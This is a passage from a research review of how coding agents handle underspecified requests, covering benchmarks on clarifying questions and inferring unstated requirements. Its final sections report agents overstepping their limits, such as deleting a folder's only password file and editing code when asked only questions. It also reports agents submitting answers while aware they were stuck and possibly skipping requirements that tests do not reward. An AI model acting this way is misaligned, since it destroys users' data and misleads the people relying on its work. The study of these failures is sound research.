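| Also without reproduction steps | 56.6% |
| Also without desired behaviour (problem statement only) | 48.1% |

The other three models followed the same pattern. Removing the desired behaviour lowered scores by 7.1 to 8.9 points, a statistically significant drop for each model. Removing the additional information, environment details and reproduction steps lowered scores by a combined average of 1.8 points, with no significant loss at any stage.

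A likely reason is that an agent can check software versions itself and can often work out how to trigger a bug by running the code, but the desired behaviour is harder to determine. If a user writes that a program crashes on empty input, the agent can reproduce the crash but still not know whether the program should return an empty result or display an error message. The user may know, and the project's documentation or similar functions may contain a hint.

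Kim and colleagues removed the reproduction steps while the request still described the desired behaviour, so their experiment doesn't show how much the steps help without that description. The steps might be more useful then, since an example of the bug can hint at what the user expected. Some bugs are also hard to trigger without instructions, even if removing the steps has an average effect close to zero.

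Removing the motivation from feature requests lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. The evidence is weaker here because only one of the four models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had a significant loss (7.1 points). Kim and colleagues think feature requests depend less on extra information because the problem statement already describes what the user wants. This would also explain why scores fell less on feature requests than on bug fixes in the main test.

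Giving the models the same information in casual language made little difference. Their average result didn't change on bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points on feature requests, and none of the eight comparisons was significant. Users therefore don't need to imitate a formal bug report. Kim and colleagues advise adding the desired behaviour for a bug or the motivation for a feature, but they acknowledge that some users leave these out because they haven't worked them out.

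### Long prompts and missing replies

A real prompt can fill a page without describing the desired behaviour. The average prompt in SWE-chat was 1,427 characters long, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 in the conventional benchmarks that Kim and colleagues examined. Most prompts contain only a problem statement, but the average can still be this high because a pasted error message counts as part of that statement. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about an engineer who tests models, gives the extreme example of a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to an error) followed by the word "fix".

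The prompt also doesn't contain everything the user has told the agent. Programmers often keep standing instructions in a project file, and Kim and colleagues excluded these files from their measurements of length. If a file says that functions in the project should never crash on bad input, a one-line bug report may be enough.

The larger limitation of the RealSWE experiment is that no user replies to the agent. The agent gets one message, and the tests score whatever it produces. In SWE-chat, by contrast, users often correct the agent and let it try again. With such corrections, some of the tasks that account for the 6.4 points would probably succeed in the end, but they would take another round of work and more of the user's time. The RealSWE agent also can't get an answer to a question, whereas agents can in benchmarks with a simulated user, such as *SWE-INTERACT* (2026).

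### Rewritten issues and private sessions

Before RealSWE, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025) tried to make benchmark prompts more realistic in *Saving SWE-Bench*. They rewrote existing tasks as user queries, following patterns they had observed in real conversations between developers and agents. Kim and colleagues object that these rewrites changed several things at once, such as the information and the wording, so nobody can tell which change caused a drop in performance. They make this point to justify their own design, but it is fair, because RealSWE's finding that information matters much more than style depends on having changed the two separately.

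Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, built its benchmark, CursorBench, from real sessions. Jain explains that the company traces code its engineers committed back to the request that led an agent to write it, so each task combines a real request with a solution that somebody accepted. The task descriptions are deliberately short. Agents grade the results because fixed tests would often reject valid solutions to vague requests. Jain argues that public benchmarks either penalise such solutions or add artificial requirements to rule them out.

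The tasks can also contain user mistakes. Anthropic describes one in which the prompt blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model challenges the claim or follows it. Neither SWE-bench Verified's review for clear descriptions nor RealSWE's deletions would produce a task like this.

CursorBench can rank models differently from public benchmarks. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's own model, Composer 2, scores 61.3% on CursorBench and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 58.2%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark, Composer 2 scores 73.7% and Opus 4.6 scores at least 75.8%. Composer 2 may be better at interpreting developers' real requests, but Cursor made both the model and the test, and the requests come from its own engineers, so the result may also reflect how well the model suits one company's habits.

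Outsiders can't settle the matter because CursorBench's tasks are private, so they can't check the tasks or the grading. Epoch AI takes the CursorBench results it reports from Cursor's leaderboard. Cursor has a good reason to keep the tasks private, since models are then less likely to have seen the answers in training.

The scores also can't show how much vague prompts lower performance. In version 4.1, the best result in early December 2026 was 65.4%, for Gemini 4 Neon. Some failures may come from misunderstood requests, but the tasks are also long and difficult. In version 4.0, Cursor added problems on understanding a user's intent, refactoring and managing long-running jobs, but it publishes only a combined score. To separate the two causes, it would also have to run the same tasks with full descriptions.

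Benchmarks built from real sessions can still have long prompts. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) presents two, with median task statements of about 348 and 203 words. One task contains six requirements, each covered by tests, much like the expert-written tasks that companies use for training. The median task in the first benchmark changes 411 lines in 8 files, compared with 62 lines in 3 files for RealSWE. Larger jobs involve more decisions, so leaving out information might do more harm there than in RealSWE, whose results don't cover jobs of that size.

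### Office work, research and general chat

All these measurements come from programming, so they don't show how often people leave out important information in office work, research or general chat. Programming is unusually easy to study because a project's history preserves the files from before the agent started and the changes the user finally accepted. Researchers could do a similar count for general chat using real requests from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. But chat logs don't come with tests, so researchers would need another way to measure how much worse the missing information made the answers.

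Kim and colleagues' categories were designed for bug reports and feature requests, and would need some adjustment for other work. The sales manager's request to clean up the customer list resembles a bug report without the desired behaviour, because she says that something is wrong with the list but not what it should look like afterwards. The bug-fix results suggest that this is the missing detail an agent would need most. Her request also requires the agent to choose between two Anas and follow a policy on personal data, and the categories cover neither problem.

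## Do current agents notice missing information and ask for it?

The RealSWE agents had nobody to ask for missing information. To test whether agents ask when they can, researchers remove some information from a task that agents can solve and give that information to a simulated user. They then run the agent on the full task, on the reduced task, and on the reduced task with questions allowed. If the success rates are F, R and Q respectively, removing the information lowers the success rate by F − R, and asking questions recovers (Q − R) / (F − R) of that loss. For example, if an agent solves 80% of the full tasks, 40% of the reduced ones, and 60% of the reduced ones when it can ask, the questions recover half of the loss.

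An agent can fall short of full recovery because it doesn't notice the missing information, asks a poor question, or uses the answer poorly.

### Noticing, asking and using the answer

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) studied the three steps separately on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary that conveys the general problem but is meant to lack the detail needed to solve it. A second copy of GPT-4o played the person who reported the issue. It had the full issue text, the developers' discussion and the paths of the files to change, and it answered "I don't have that information" when asked about anything else.

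To test whether the agent noticed missing information, the researchers randomly gave it either the full issue or the summary and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. The instructions ranged in strength from telling the agent to ask if anything was unclear to telling it that success depended on having all the relevant details.

| Model | Needed questions missed (mild) | Needless questions (mild) | Needed questions missed (strong) | Needless questions (strong) |
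|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds when the instruction was stronger. Llama asked about nearly everything, even when nothing was missing, and Qwen never asked.

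Even Claude Sonnet 4's result may overstate its ability to notice missing information. The summaries contain on average 18% of the words in the original issue, so a model can tell the two apart by length alone. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real issues that human reviewers had judged underspecified contain more code, error messages and file references than the summaries do. A request that includes a pasted error message but leaves out one decision looks much more complete than these summaries.

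For the other two steps, the prompt told the agent that the user had hidden details and required it to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and Qwen about six, but they obtained similar amounts of information, measured by how much the answers shifted a numerical representation of the text. In one issue, where a method failed on a certain kind of input, Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method it was and got the name. In another, Llama asked about known workarounds and learned nothing. Deepseek often asked about details of the code that a person reporting a bug wouldn't know.

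Agents that received useful answers didn't always fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Qwen sometimes received the path of the faulty file and then searched for the file anyway. When asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, the two older Claude models about 80%, Deepseek 59% and Llama 54%. These figures (Q / F) are higher than the share of the loss recovered, because the agents solve some of the reduced tasks without help.

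The simulated user was also unusually well informed, because it could tell the agent which files to change. Few people who report a bug know this, and an agent can usually find out by looking at the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues where it obtained file paths and 37.9% of the others. The two groups contain different issues, so the paths may not explain the whole difference.

### Deleted facts and vague phrases

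Pu and colleagues remove only one or two facts at a time. A language model splits the prompt into separate facts and gives each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (how much harm a wrong value would do) and for guessability (how easily an agent could recover the right one). The priority for removal is

criticality × (1 − guessability).

The name of an output file that a test checks for has a priority of 1, because the agent can't guess it and a wrong name fails the task. The name of an input file has a priority of 0.5 if the agent could find it by listing the folder.

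These scores are only estimates, so the researchers also run agents on each reduced task. They call an omission outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed but the end results vary, and benign if every run succeeds. When all runs fail in the same way, a judge model checks whether the agents correctly completed a different task, as with the request that lost its age range. The collection has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants.

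The "outcome-critical" label depends partly on the agent, because one model may reasonably guess a missing detail that another can't. Without asking, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them.

The main results cover three benchmarks, including MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

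| Benchmark and model | Full task | Reduced task | Reduced task, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MCP-Atlas* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro* | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

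On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 31 of the 53 points it lost. GPT-5.2 seems to do better on reduced coding tasks than on full ones, but the 100 reduced tasks come from 75 originals, so some originals count more than once. On TheAgentCompany, asking questions raised success by only 4 to 7 points. The agents fail many of those tasks even with complete instructions.

GPT-5.2 gained the most on code, but it also asked the most questions. Among attempts that contained any question, a judge model found needless questions in 38% of those by GPT-5.2 and 8% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. It found that GPT-5.2 had asked too little in 21% of its attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 31%.

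The method can also replace a fact with a vague phrase instead of deleting it. One task asks for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gives the exact colour code. After deletion, the request only says to change the background colour, while the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue". On 233 reduced office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6% after a deletion and 19.2% after a vague replacement. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase leads the agent to make a wrong assumption confidently, whereas a deletion can leave an obvious gap. This is plausible because "the file" reads like a reference to something the agent should already know. But they tested one model and measured how often it succeeded, not how often it noticed the problem. The 285 published variants all use deletion, so results on them may understate the trouble that ordinary vague language causes.

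### Gaps that appear during the work

Even a careful reader may not notice what a request is missing until the work has begun. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks around such cases in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, half in software projects and half in writing database queries. Human annotators inserted three to five "blockers" (missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictions) into each task. In one task, a user wants a count of quick pit stops in motor races, but the database doesn't define "quick".

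The agent asks through a tool, behind which a language model compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question matches a blocker, the tool returns the answer; otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Precision P is the share of the agent's questions that match a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves. Their harmonic mean, Ask-F1, penalises both silence and a flood of questions:

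Ask-F1 = 2 × P × recall / (P + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when the prompt contained all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, their success rate fell from 67%–85% to 1%–9%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in both domains when it had to ask. It resolved 61% of the database blockers but only 35% of the software ones. Roughly half of its database questions and a quarter of its software questions were relevant.

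The agents' judgement looks worse when measured by success rate than by recall, because passing a task requires an answer to every blocker. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four only 41% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also rejected tasks that models could pass more than 5% of the time without asking. This makes questions necessary, but excludes the many everyday gaps where a sensible guess is good enough.

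Their most useful experiment for agent design took away Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database, leaving it only the task description and the question tool. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent told to ask all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of these blockers. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as task-alignment problems, Claude did notice a problem, writing in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway.

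The tool counts a question as irrelevant if it matches no listed blocker, even if a colleague would have found it sensible. Precision therefore measures agreement with the annotators' list. Precision also ignores the order of the questions, which matters to a user who may lose patience. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming requests, counts the turns an agent needs. Given a request to "organize" a list, one model immediately asked whether to sort it and in which order. Another first asked about the structure of the items and how to handle their ID numbers, and took three turns to reach the sorting order. A third sorted by ID without asking anything.

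### When the answer arrives

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as the agent works. They switched off the agent's question tool in 84 of the reduced tasks made by Pu and colleagues, then inserted the missing fact as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the agent normally needed for the full task.

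Their model of the problem starts from the agent's commitment, C(t), which is the share of its actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact. If V(t) is the gain from an answer at time t, then

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

The sales manager's agent could ask "Which Ana?" before or after cleaning the customer list and the answer would be equally useful, but it would no longer help once the agent had sent the list to the wrong person.

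The results on MCP-Atlas resemble this model when the prompt leaves out the goal of the task. Agents passed 40% of these tasks if they never learned the goal and 80% if they had the full prompt. Learning the goal after 10% of the work raised the pass rate to 78%, but learning it after 30% raised it only to 50%, and after 70% it was no better than never learning it. When the prompt left out where to find the data, providing that information early helped less, but the benefit declined more slowly with delay.

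In software repair, by contrast, late answers still helped. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents passed 46% of the tasks with a missing goal when they got no answer, and 71% when they got one after 90% of the work. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo its earlier actions, which is often false for code. Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that an answer in the second half of the work is worse than none, but in their own results on SWE-Bench Pro, late answers helped with all four kinds of missing information. The exact percentages are uncertain because the goal results cover only 18 combinations of task and model on MCP-Atlas and 21 on SWE-Bench Pro.

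The researchers also let three models choose when to ask, giving each 100 sessions on office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that no model asks at the best time. But their estimate of the best time to ask about goals comes mainly from the short tool-use tasks in MCP-Atlas. On the office tasks, an answer about the goal made no reliable difference at any point, so the sessions can't show that these agents would have done better by asking earlier.

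### Questions about a whole program

A request to build something from scratch leaves far more open than a bug report. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 341 games, small apps and websites. The opening request averages 13 tokens, while the hidden document behind it lists an average of 193 requirements. The model can question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds and must then write its own requirements document. A judge model gives each hidden requirement 1 if the model's document covers it, 0 if it omits it and −1 if it contradicts it, and the document's score is the average.

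GPT-5.6 Sol simulated three users based on types from SWE-chat. On average across the six models tested, 45% of questions to the expert nitpicker clarified at least one requirement, compared with 18% for the vague requester and 21% for the mind changer. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the six models, usually stopped after two or three rounds with the expert. It continued for 14 or 15 rounds with the vague requester, but 92% of its questions to that user clarified nothing.

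The model with the least productive questions wrote the best documents. Only 20% of GPT-5.6 Sol's questions clarified a requirement, compared with 33% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its documents scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.36. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model must also understand and combine what it learns. Their figures suggest another explanation, that GPT-5.6 Sol could fill in requirements without asking. With the expert user, it clarified 1.4 requirements per question, and its documents scored 0.84, which means that they covered at least 160 of the 193 requirements. It would have needed more than a hundred questions to learn all of these from the user, so it must have filled in most of them itself, presumably from knowledge of what such games and websites usually contain.

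A capable model may therefore be able to safely assume many of the 193 requirements. The reference documents may also be easier to predict than a real person's wishes, because a language model wrote them from older benchmark materials, and two of the researchers then checked them. Questions still helped. Documents written after a conversation were better than those written without one, and so was the software built from them.

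### Invitations to ask

Each of these experiments gives the agent a way to ask, and most of the prompts draw attention to it. Pu and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt's wording with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas. The model asked 186 questions in 300 attempts with the normal prompt, 266 when the prompt described a user sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The gain in partial task scores rose only slightly with the waiting user, from 23.3 to 25.6 points, and fell to 16.7 points with the executive.

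The rate of asking also varies between studies of the same model. On TheAgentCompany, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of attempts in Pu and colleagues' experiment but in 23% of sessions in Gulati and colleagues'. The two studies used different selections of tasks and different set-ups. A developer therefore can't expect the rate from a benchmark to hold in a product with another prompt.

Other researchers change the procedure around the model instead of the wording. Edwards and Schuster's Ask-or-Assume method, from March 2026, separates detecting gaps from writing code. The method in *CONTRA* (2026) first looks for many possible questions, then discards the unnecessary ones. In tests with four models and a limit of five questions per task, it balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than Ask-or-Assume or a plain instruction to ask, both of which often missed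 necessary questions. With the same underlying model, it also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenHands. These tests used self-contained programming problems, where an agent has little to explore before it asks.

Records of deployed agents avoid the artificial prompts, but they don show how often an agent should have asked a question. Claude Code, which has a built-in tool for questions, asked them in about 3% of turns in SWE-chat. That rate can't be compared directly with the benchmark rates, which count whole attempts with at least one question. It is also unclear how many of the other turns needed a question, because nobody has marked the points where the user knew something the agent didn't. A company could estimate this by having users review a sample of their own sessions and mark the assumptions they would have wanted the agent to check.

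## Can agents work out requirements that the user never states?

A clarifying question only helps if the user knows the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", but the request logs show that most of the payments that timed out had gone through and only the response had failed to arrive. A module that simply paid again would charge those customers twice. The owner can't warn the agent about this because they think the payments failed, so the agent has to find it in the logs.

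Liu and colleagues distinguish between stated, true and inferred requirements. The stated requirements are those in the user's instruction, which reflects a partial and possibly mistaken understanding of the job. The true requirements are the conditions the finished work has to meet, whether or not anyone has noticed them. The inferred requirements are the agent's current estimate of the true ones. This estimate starts from the instruction and should change as the agent reads files and runs experiments. In the shop example, the stated requirement is to retry the payment, and the true requirements include charging each order exactly once.

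Formally, each true requirement r_i is a check that gives 1 if the state of the project, x, meets it and 0 if not. The outcome is their product,

U(x) = r_1(x) × r_2(x) × … × r_n(x),

so a single unmet requirement makes it zero. The agent can learn of a missing requirement from a user who has already run into the damage, or it can find the requirement itself before delivering anything. Liu and colleagues call success by the second route "outcome alignment", and in October 2026 they published a benchmark for it, TiGanEval. In the clarification tests described so far, the simulated user held the missing answers. In TiGanEval, the project holds them.

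### How often the project has the answer

Liu and colleagues had annotators read 100 sessions from SWE-chat, with an average of 17 user messages each. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. Users added real requirements in later messages, and the annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of these before the user mentioned them.

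According to the paper's abstract, the agent could have inferred these requirements "from the project", but the annotators counted as evidence everything that came before the user's message, including errors and results from the agent's own work. Some of that evidence didn't exist when the session began. The annotators also knew what the user went on to say, which can make a requirement look more predictable than it was, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed. Even if the figure is accurate, the user would still have to supply almost half of the later requirements.

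### Hiding requirements in a project

TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, which cover machine-learning experiments, online systems, and studies of devices and operations. Liu and colleagues converted fully specified tasks with a pipeline called TiGanTrans, which uses the language model Claude Opus 5 in four roles.

The planner lists five true requirements and invents a project owner who knows only some of them and may be wrong about the cause of the problem. For each requirement the owner doesn't know, the planner chooses a file, record or experiment that would reveal it. The builder then creates the project, a private grader and two versions of the request, one complete and one partial. The project's records can show what happened but can't state the rule behind it. The auditor searches for leaks and checks that the complete request is enough to solve the task. The calibrator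 runs agents on both versions and determines whether each failure was the agent's fault or due to a defect in the task.

Human experts then reviewed every task by running agents on it and reading the transcripts. They repaired a task if its parts were inconsistent, the request was implausible, a file made a requirement too obvious, or the evidence didn't point to one required behaviour. The last check matters most, because without it an agent could fail for making a different but equally reasonable inference.

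GPT-5.6 Terra plays the owner, without access to the true requirements or the score. The agent can submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, the grader picks the most important unmet requirement and gives the simulated owner a prewritten description of what somebody using the work would notice, such as a customer paying twice. The owner then writes a complaint. The agent may ask questions at any time, but if the owner doesn't know the answer, the agent has to find it in the project.

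In one task, an owner named Marek wants a nightly check that compares a company's running services with their declared settings. He mentions that an earlier script one night reported every service as changed, only because the machines had listed their settings in a different order. The new check must ignore the order, which is the only one of the five requirements that he states. The agent can learn the other four from recorded runs and the project's documentation. One of them is that a problem lasting several nights should remain a single entry in the log.

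GPT-5.6 Luna met all five requirements in one submission when it had the complete request, but its first submission from Marek's message met only one. Marek complained about duplicate log entries, and Luna's repair also met another requirement that he hadn't mentioned. Luna needed two more complaints to meet the rest. Kimi K3 found two unstated requirements in the records before it submitted anything. GPT-5.6 Sol met two of the five requirements in its first submission and made no further progress, even though Marek complained twice about the log entries.

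### What the models missed

Liu and colleagues tested twelve models. The table gives the results for eight and leaves out four small models that mostly failed even with complete instructions. A task counts as complete only if the agent meets all five requirements.

| Model | Complete tasks, full request | Complete tasks, partial request, first submission | Complete tasks, partial request, fourth submission | Requirements met, full request | Requirements met, partial request, first submission |
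|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 88.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 91.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 84.1% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 92.2% | 68.8% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 94.1% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 94.4% | 66.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 93.1% | 58.4% |
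| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 82.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |

On the first submission, the partial request lowered the success rate by 53 to 67 points and the share of individual requirements met by 23 to 43 points. The success rate fell further because, as in HiL-Bench, an agent that misses one requirement fails the whole task.

The partial requests state none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%, an average of about 0.7 per task. On their first submission, the eight models met between 2.1 and 3.5 requirements per task, so on average each model satisfied at least one unstated requirement, and the best satisfied nearly three. The models clearly infer a good deal of what the requests leave out, but seldom all of it.

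Agents meet some unstated requirements through ordinary competence. In a control condition, Liu and colleagues told the agents to do exactly what the owner asked and nothing more, and the agents still met 1.3 to 2.5 requirements per task. When the prompt instead described the owner's messages as evidence about the project, the same models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements. An instruction to look beyond the request therefore helps considerably, and it would be easy to add to a product.

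TiGanEval is harsher than typical use. In the SWE-chat sample, 44% of first instructions omitted nothing important, whereas every partial request in TiGanEval omits at least three of five requirements. The calibrator also checked that the full and partial versions of each task produced different results, which favours tasks with a large gap. The 53- to 67-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of what users lose in practice, but it is better evidence that agents can score well on complete instructions without being able to fill in incomplete ones. None of the eight models tested came from Anthropic or Google, and Liu and colleagues did not try training a model to improve its performance.

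### Complaints and plans

After four submissions, no model matched its own result with the full request, but some came close on the software tasks. Kimi K3 completed 82.5% of them by the fourth submission, compared with 90.0% when it had the full request. By then, a real owner might have run into three defects. On the research tasks, the best model reached only 29.2% after four submissions, compared with 58.3% with the full request. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a missed software requirement usually shows up when the agent runs something, while a badly chosen range or a missing control in a study produces no error message, so the agent has to notice it by reading.

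An agent with four submissions gets only three complaints, each about one requirement. If its first submission meets one of the five requirements and it then fixes only what the owner reports, it can meet at most four. To meet all five, it has to infer at least one requirement the owner hasn't mentioned, as Luna did when it fixed two after one complaint.

Most agents did not reliably fix even the requirements that were reported to them. The eight models fixed 45% of reported requirements by the next submission and another 15% by the one after. They fixed the remaining 40% in neither, although the same model could meet 84% of those when the full request stated the rule. In one task, the owner reports that a program sometimes finishes a data transfer without releasing its connection. The full rule also covers transfers that fail or stop halfway, forbids reading after the connection closes,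 and requires an error if anyone tries to read the same response twice. A complaint about one leaked connection gives the agent little reason to think of the last condition. The project is supposed to contain evidence for that condition, but the agent still has to connect it to the complaint.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding a planning phase with three models. The agent investigated the project without edit access, wrote a plan, and then carried it out. With planning, Luna met 45.9% of requirements, up from 41.6%, but completed no more tasks. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse on both measures, and Kimi met 55.3% of requirements, down from 68.8%. The agents often stopped investigating too early and were then prompted to follow an incomplete plan. This was one simple design, and nobody reviewed the plan. An owner who saw a plan to retry every failed payment might have asked what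 happens if the first payment went through.

### How agents mishandled the evidence

An audit of 100 failed attempts at the partial requests, covering all twelve models, assigned one main cause to each failure.

| Cause of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25 |
| A test run by the agent showed the violation, but the agent never fixed it | 21 |
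| The agent repaired the reported case but not the general problem | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent got stuck, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that most failures come from poor use of evidence. The benchmark partly guarantees this, because the project always contains evidence for every requirement. The breakdown within the first five rows is more informative. Only five agents failed mainly because they never ran the right experiment. Another 21 had the violation in their own output, so telling them to explore more would not help much.

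Training may contribute to the problem. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, suggests that agents may recognise an implicit requirement but skip it because test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour the tests don't cover. The programs that run agents also often include instructions to make minimal changes. This could explain why an agent would notice a violation and leave it alone, but Liu and colleagues' audit can't distinguish that from a failure to recognise the violation.

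### A clear goal with unstated practices

Users who know what they want still don't mention ordinary engineering practices in their requests. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) tests how agents handle such requests, using 100 tasks from recent changes to 12 open-source projects. The requests describe the desired behaviour much as a product manager would in a chat message, and leave the design to the agent. According to Snorkel AI, the median request is 31% as long as the median in SWE-Bench Pro.

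Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the project, lists three things a grader can fairly check. The first is behaviour the request asks for. The second is a consistent practice in the codebase that affects how the software works. For example, if the codebase already has a system for checking users' identities, an agent shouldn't invent another for one new feature. The third is general good practice with no reasonable alternative, such as splitting up a response that might otherwise contain 20 million items. A grader shouldn't fail an agent for naming a folder "stages" when the original developer chose "steps".

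An agent can work out requirements in the third category without evidence from the project, because any competent engineer would know them. For the second category, it has to read existing code. In both categories, the user's goal is correct and the agent only has to carry it out well. The shop owner's request is harder because carrying out the proposed solution well would still charge customers twice.

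On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 passes the basic checks on 57.9% of the tasks, and on 34.7% it also meets a minimum standard of code quality. Neither figure measures how much the short requests lower the success rate, because the tasks are also long and difficult. Ehrenberg's team also wrote guided versions with much more information, and agents solved all but about five of them. The tasks are therefore possible, but Snorkel AI doesn't report each model's success rate on the guided versions, so the results with short and guided requests can't be compared as they can in TiGanEval.

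Outside programming, the best evidence comes from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, who tested 16 models on 205 scenarios for a phone assistant. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of them. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, which partly explains this rate. Many of the hidden requirements are limits on what the agent may do, such as not deleting old files before checking for backups. An agent that tries to do everything the user might want could do badly on these.

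### Doing more than the user asked

Suppose the shop's logs also show that an older script has charged forty customers twice. The agent could infer, probably correctly, that the owner would want to refund them. To do the requested job properly, the agent must make the new module charge each order only once, but sending refunds is a separate job that would move money without the owner's agreement.

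TiGanEval doesn't test this distinction. Its score is based on the five requirements, and according to the agent's prompt, the owner's messages are not a specification. In Marek's task, the agent could edit only one file in the project. An agent that tends to do too much would rarely lose points under these conditions.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency directly. They call an action overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data and the request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly. In one scenario, the user asked Claude Code to tidy a folder, and it deleted all five files there: two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

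Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had authorised, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. Complete training prompts also state such limits. The long version of the customer-list task included "Change nothing else", and an agent that always sees such a sentence gets no practice in working out the limits for itself.

The program around the model had an even larger effect. Across the models Qu and colleagues tested, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, while OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The researchers switched off the permission checks that some products offer, so people who use those checks may face less risk.

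Agents sometimes edit files when the user has only asked a question. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real SWE-chat sessions and had a language model continue each one as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked whether a change was feasible, one agent made the change. The counts include edits to comments and documentation, and a human reviewer who ignored these edits disagreed with the automatic judge on three of ten cases. Some users who ask why a program is slow hope the agent will fix it, so these edits are also inferences about what the user wants.

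Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra appear in both this study and TiGanEval. Kimi met more of the unstated requirements than Terra and also made more unrequested edits. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison suggests that developers who train an agent to infer more should also measure how often it makes unrequested changes.

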